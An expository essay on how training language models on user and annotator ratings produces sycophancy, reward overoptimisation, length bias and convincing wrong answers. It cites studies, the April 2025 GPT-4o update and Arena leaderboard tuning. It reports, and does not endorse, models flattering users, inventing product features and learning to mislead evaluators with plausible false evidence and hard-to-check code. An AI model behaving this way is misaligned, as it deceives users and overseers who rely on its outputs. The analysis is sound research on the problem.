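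The knowledge that makes personalisation useful also makes it risky. A model that has learned which arguments persuade a person could use them to sell something, or gradually shift the person's preferences towards whatever suits the company. It could keep confirming what the user already believes, or infer health problems or political views from apparently harmless habits. If it satisfies the user's current tastes too well, they may never develop new ones. About 12% of PRISM respondents asked for an AI that adapts to the user or the situation, but about 1% explicitly didn't want one that does, and 18% objected to AI that tries to influence them.

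Gârbacea replies that a shared model influences people too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. As a compromise, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalisation", in which tone, length, format and difficulty would adapt to the user, while facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. Sensitive subjects would fall in between, with extra safeguards.

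A model can reasonably adapt its tone to users while keeping the facts fixed, but ratings alone won't enforce that limit. The user who thought the vaccine answers were propaganda would presumably have given them low scores. A reward model trained on those scores can't distinguish an objection to the tone from an objection to the facts. Developers would need to check accuracy separately and give that check priority over the user's approval.

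### Approval before and after the outcome

A personal reward model can also learn perfectly what a user likes and still serve that user badly. A shopper may be delighted to hear that a cheap television has the resolution she needs, then find out when it arrives that it doesn't.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether later feedback would train a better model. Their chatbot advised shoppers choosing among three products. It could see each product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers then scored how much the shopper actually benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

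The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the shopper learned how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. They delayed the second set of ratings because an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. It can't improve the simulated outcome that way, because the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's description of the product.

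Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the version trained on them and the version trained on later ratings. But people who used the version trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, training on immediate ratings led a related model to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The effect also appeared outside shopping, on a set of hallucination tests where the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training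 on later ratings and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ones.

The shopping task suits the method unusually well because the buyer couldn't check the chatbot's claims, the outcome was known within minutes, and the researchers knew exactly what counted as a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also used simulated ratings for training, so the experiment doesn't show how much real shoppers' immediate ratings would have distorted a chatbot's training. For a request about Hastings, the outcome might be a mark on a history essay three weeks later, and a story may have no outcome beyond the reader's memory of it. But crude versions of later feedback are easy to collect. Mozannar and colleagues, for example, checked whether programmers had kept a suggestion a minute after accepting it.

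### Advice that people like too much

Advice about a personal dispute is harder to rate than advice about a television. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

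The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They had instructed the model to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other participants' behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

People who talked to the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. But they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They were about as likely as the others to describe the model as objective or fair, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply.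 The effects were in the same direction, and were larger for how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends.

The experiment compared flattery only with condemnation, not with balanced advice or no advice, so it can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or condemnation made them more willing. It also isn't surprising that people prefer a model that takes their side to one that calls their behaviour morally unacceptable.

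Apologising isn't always the right thing to do, either. In the experiment with imagined disputes, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also measured only what people said they would do.

Even so, the ratings did not reveal the possible harm. In the imagined disputes, people gave higher marks to the advice that most readers of the forum would have considered wrong. A developer choosing between the two versions by user approval would have picked the flattering one, although it was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

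Later feedback would help less here than it did with televisions, because a shopper finds out that the screen has the wrong resolution, while someone who never apologises may not learn that the other person was waiting for an apology. A better experiment would include a group given balanced advice and a group given none, and would ask both people in each dispute a month later whether they were still speaking.

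## What happens when a model is trained to raise its ratings

Cheng and colleagues instructed their model to flatter people, but training on ratings can produce flattery without instruction because it makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever earned them the score. The general problem, that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target, is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

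### Keeping the best of 16

Ratings can be a fair guide to the quality of the texts a model already writes but a poor target for training. Suppose a text's rating is its quality plus its surface appeal, such as a neat layout or a confident tone. Quality and appeal are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the model writes two texts, the higher-rated one is better 75% of the time, which would be a respectable result for a real reward model.

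Suppose a developer generates a batch of texts and keeps only the highest-rated one. The table shows how far above average that text will be.

| Texts in the batch | Rating of the chosen text | Its quality | Quality if the developer could choose on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.56 |
| 16 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.77 |
| 1,000 | +4.58 | +2.29 | +3.24 |

With 16 texts, the rating rises by 2.50. Half of that rise comes from better quality, because quality and appeal vary equally. If appeal had four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of the rise would come from quality.

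Quality keeps rising with batch size in this example only because very high appeal is as rare as very high quality. Suppose instead that 99 texts in 100 have no surface appeal, and the hundredth uses a trick that adds 10 to its rating. The variance of appeal is about the same as before. The best-rated of 16 texts is 1.51 above average in quality, but the best-rated of 100 is only 1.09 above average. This is because most batches of 100 contain the trick, while most batches of 16 don't, and a text that uses it gets the top rating whatever its quality. If appeal instead has a heavy tail, so that bigger batches keep turning up more extreme cases, the gain in quality eventually shrinks towards zero.

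Reinforcement learning can also find such tricks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible answers to a prompt, one of them rare and bad but scored highly by the reward model. For example, the answers could be entries on the Battle of Hastings: an accurate one (quality 0.9), a vague one (0.6) and a confident but false one (0.4). The reward is 60% quality and 40% appeal. Only the false entry has any appeal, set at 1 for this illustration. The table shows how often the model writes each entry when training best balances the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

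| Strength of the drift penalty | Accurate | Vague | False | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Before training, the reward model picks the better of two different entries 92% of the time, because the false entry hardly ever comes up. Light training improves the language model by making accurate entries more common than vague ones. Heavier training raises the reward further but lowers quality, because the language model now mostly writes the false entry. Testing the reward model on the starting model's output would have revealed little of this problem.

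### Past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker drift penalties, and asked annotators to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but as it increased, the annotators' preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, until people liked the summaries with higher rewards less.

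One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. An overoptimised model's summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The same model's output also used "stubbornly postponees" for a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge, and most of its summaries ended with swearing and a plea for help. Ziegler and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in 2019, when letting a model drift further from its starting point earned a higher reward but made its text less natural.

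Mapping the curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

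They did this in two ways, by keeping the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, measured in nats, the gain in the gold score fits these formulas:

Best of n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

In both formulas, a sets how much the gold score gains at first, and b sets how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a / 2b, where it is half of what it would be if the initial slope had continued. The reinforcement learning gain peaks later, at d = exp(a/b − 1), and declines more slowly.

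The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted to data already collected. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but reached its peak at about the same drift.

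In the bell-curve example, quality always rises with the rating, so the example cannot explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length readers want.

The experiment's main limitation is that the gold judge is itself a reward model. The experiment can show the harm from copying the gold judge's scores imperfectly, but not the harm from faults in those scores. If the gold judge scores confident nonsense too highly, a model that learns to write more of it will appear to improve.

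### More comparisons, smaller gains

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the problem much like the choice among 16 texts, as picking from a set of random draws with imperfect information about which is best. In their theory, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly with

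√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no more quality and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which justifies only about a quarter more drift.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root fit better for the larger reward models. On either curve, further gains take far more comparisons. Repeating the gain made by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons if the square-root curve continued, or 150 million if the plain log curve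 did.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and their judge was again a model. They propose testing with human preferences and with training next.

Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before a model has gone through its comparisons once. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less under these methods than a 1-billion-parameter model.

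### Paying for length

Length is the best-documented example of a superficially appealing feature that training exaggerates. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training.

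They also trained models without a learned reward. Instead, the reward was higher the closer an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table gives each model's win rate against the model it started from.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
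| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The reward models were trained on tens of thousands of preferences, yet they had no clear advantage over counting tokens. However, the win rates came from language models imitating annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may also favour longer text.

A bias towards long text can't fully explain these win rates, though. When the researchers kept the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length alone won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model learned to add description instead. Without the penalty, its win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

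Readers may want some of the extra length, since longer summaries of Reddit posts also covered more. But a developer who knows only that the trained model wins 58% of comparisons can't tell whether it has learned to write better answers or just longer ones.

### Wrong answers that look right

A doubled word count or a summariser that swears is easy to notice. A model that makes its mistakes harder to find would be more dangerous, because the people checking it would report that it had improved. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on two tasks with known correct answers.

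In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Arena. Thirty-five experienced readers, all native English speakers, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

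In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for difficult problems, which had an average of about 34 unit tests each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, the evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programming |
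|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong human verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 points with the Arena reward and 18.3 points in programming. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues calculated these shares only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training, although the researchers counted "unsure" as disagreeing with the model.

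Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. The evaluators also kept trying. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

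Training changed the model's arguments in ways that would fool a hurried reader. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, with plausible statistics. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators easily saw that it was wrong.

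This can happen without any intention to deceive. Training made whatever people approved of more common, including wrong answers whose errors they couldn't see. The study also tested a method that detects bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but the method did little better than guessing on the study's own models.

### How far the result reaches

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so instead of using ratings they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. They did this after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute was reasonable, since it correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators correlated with one another (0.63). But a model trained to pass two easy tests will naturally do well when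 people check its programs with a few easy tests of their own, so the programming result is at least as much a warning about weak tests as about human preferences.

The question-answering result comes from actual human judgements, but the judges had little time. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so in three minutes they could only search for relevant lines. The paper lists the question and the two options as training inputs, but not the passage. If the list is complete, neither the answering model nor the reward model could consult the passage, and inventing good evidence would have been one of the few ways to increase the reward. However, the paper also describes the models quoting selectively from passages, which suggests that they had some access to the text.

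A further experiment suggests that the models, which all had about 7 billion parameters, were capable of becoming more accurate. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, correctness rose, and people's false approvals rose far less than before. The models had learned something else from the flawed rewards. Larger models might be correct more often, which would reduce the problem, but they might also write more convincing errors. Repeating the experiment with current models of several sizes, and varying evaluators' time from three minutes to an hour, would show which effect is stronger.

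### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

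A useful signal can reverse the direction of training if it is weighted too heavily. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the frank reply leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training favors the flattering reply even though neither reward model has changed.

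*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a few testers found OpenAI's model slightly "off", but the company released it after users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. The A/B tests and the new reward both relied on users' immediate reactions, so the tests were poorly suited to detecting a fault that the reward had encouraged.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. OpenAI has given no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs reward is a plausible main cause, but outsiders can't check it. The case does show that replacing paid annotators with real users doesn't solve the problem, because these ratings came from the people the model was supposed to help.

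### Tuning for the leaderboard

Public rankings give companies another reason to train models to win approval. Wen and colleagues note that companies use Arena's ratings to train and advertise models as well as to evaluate them.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, then the second highest. The rating came from an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. The released model later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

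Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) then argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking favoured large companies. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and the paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The ranking's operators replied that such testing helps companies find the version people like best, and that it was open to other developers too.

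Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions rewards luck as well as merit. Suppose all 27 are equally good and random error in each measured rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will still be about 20 points too high. Collecting new votes on the chosen version removes this inflation. If the versions really differ, new votes will confirm that people prefer the winner, but they won't show why people prefer it.

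Arena's style control adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the adjusted rating estimates which model people would prefer if both answers had the same style. But the adjustment corrects only for features its operators measure. A company could still raise its model's rating by making the model more flattering or more confident, since flattery and confidence are harder to measure than formatting.

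### What the defences can do

Developers' standard defence is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting version. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone, the model produced useful description with the penalty and padding without it. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given amount of drift, it did not raise the gold score but did raise the small reward model's score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. A strong penalty also blocks good changes. Tripling the penalty cut the WebGPT model's answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the model then won only 45% of comparisons with the normally trained one.

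Fresh ratings are more promising in theory, because annotators can mark down a new trick once the model starts using it. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers divide the same total drift, d, into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold score should be higher than after a single round by b × d × log k. At the point where a single round would have peaked, four rounds would multiply the gain by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that progress adds up across rounds, which the researchers did not test. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites later work in which overoptimisation persisted despite repeated rounds.

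Even in theory, new rounds reduce only the growing failure on unfamiliar text, which b describes. They don't remove a bias that was there from the start. For example, annotators who overvalue a confident tone in the first round will probably still overvalue it in later rounds.

Correcting the reward model for a known bias has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The original model had apparently relied mostly on length. Adding artificial comparisons to the data worked better, halving the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. In the 2024 study of direct preference optimisation, a correction for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have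 made it worse.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* proposes using a repaired reward model's scores to estimate, before training, which of the language model's habits will change, in which direction and by how much. This could reveal, for example, that a penalty on length will also remove useful examples. But the method can only forecast changes in habits that someone has thought to check. A list of known biases might have included length but not the tangled programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

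Stopping training early doesn't require such a list, but it requires a measure of quality that the training hasn't distorted. Ordinary annotators could see when Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human approval kept rising while correctness did not improve, so a developer watching approval would have had no reason to stop.

A developer could test whether training makes encyclopedia entries more accurate or only raises their ratings. The developer would save ten versions of the model during training and have historians check 50 entries from each against sources, without telling them which version wrote which. At half an hour per entry and $60 an hour, this would cost $15,000, far less than the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a modest contract for comparisons.
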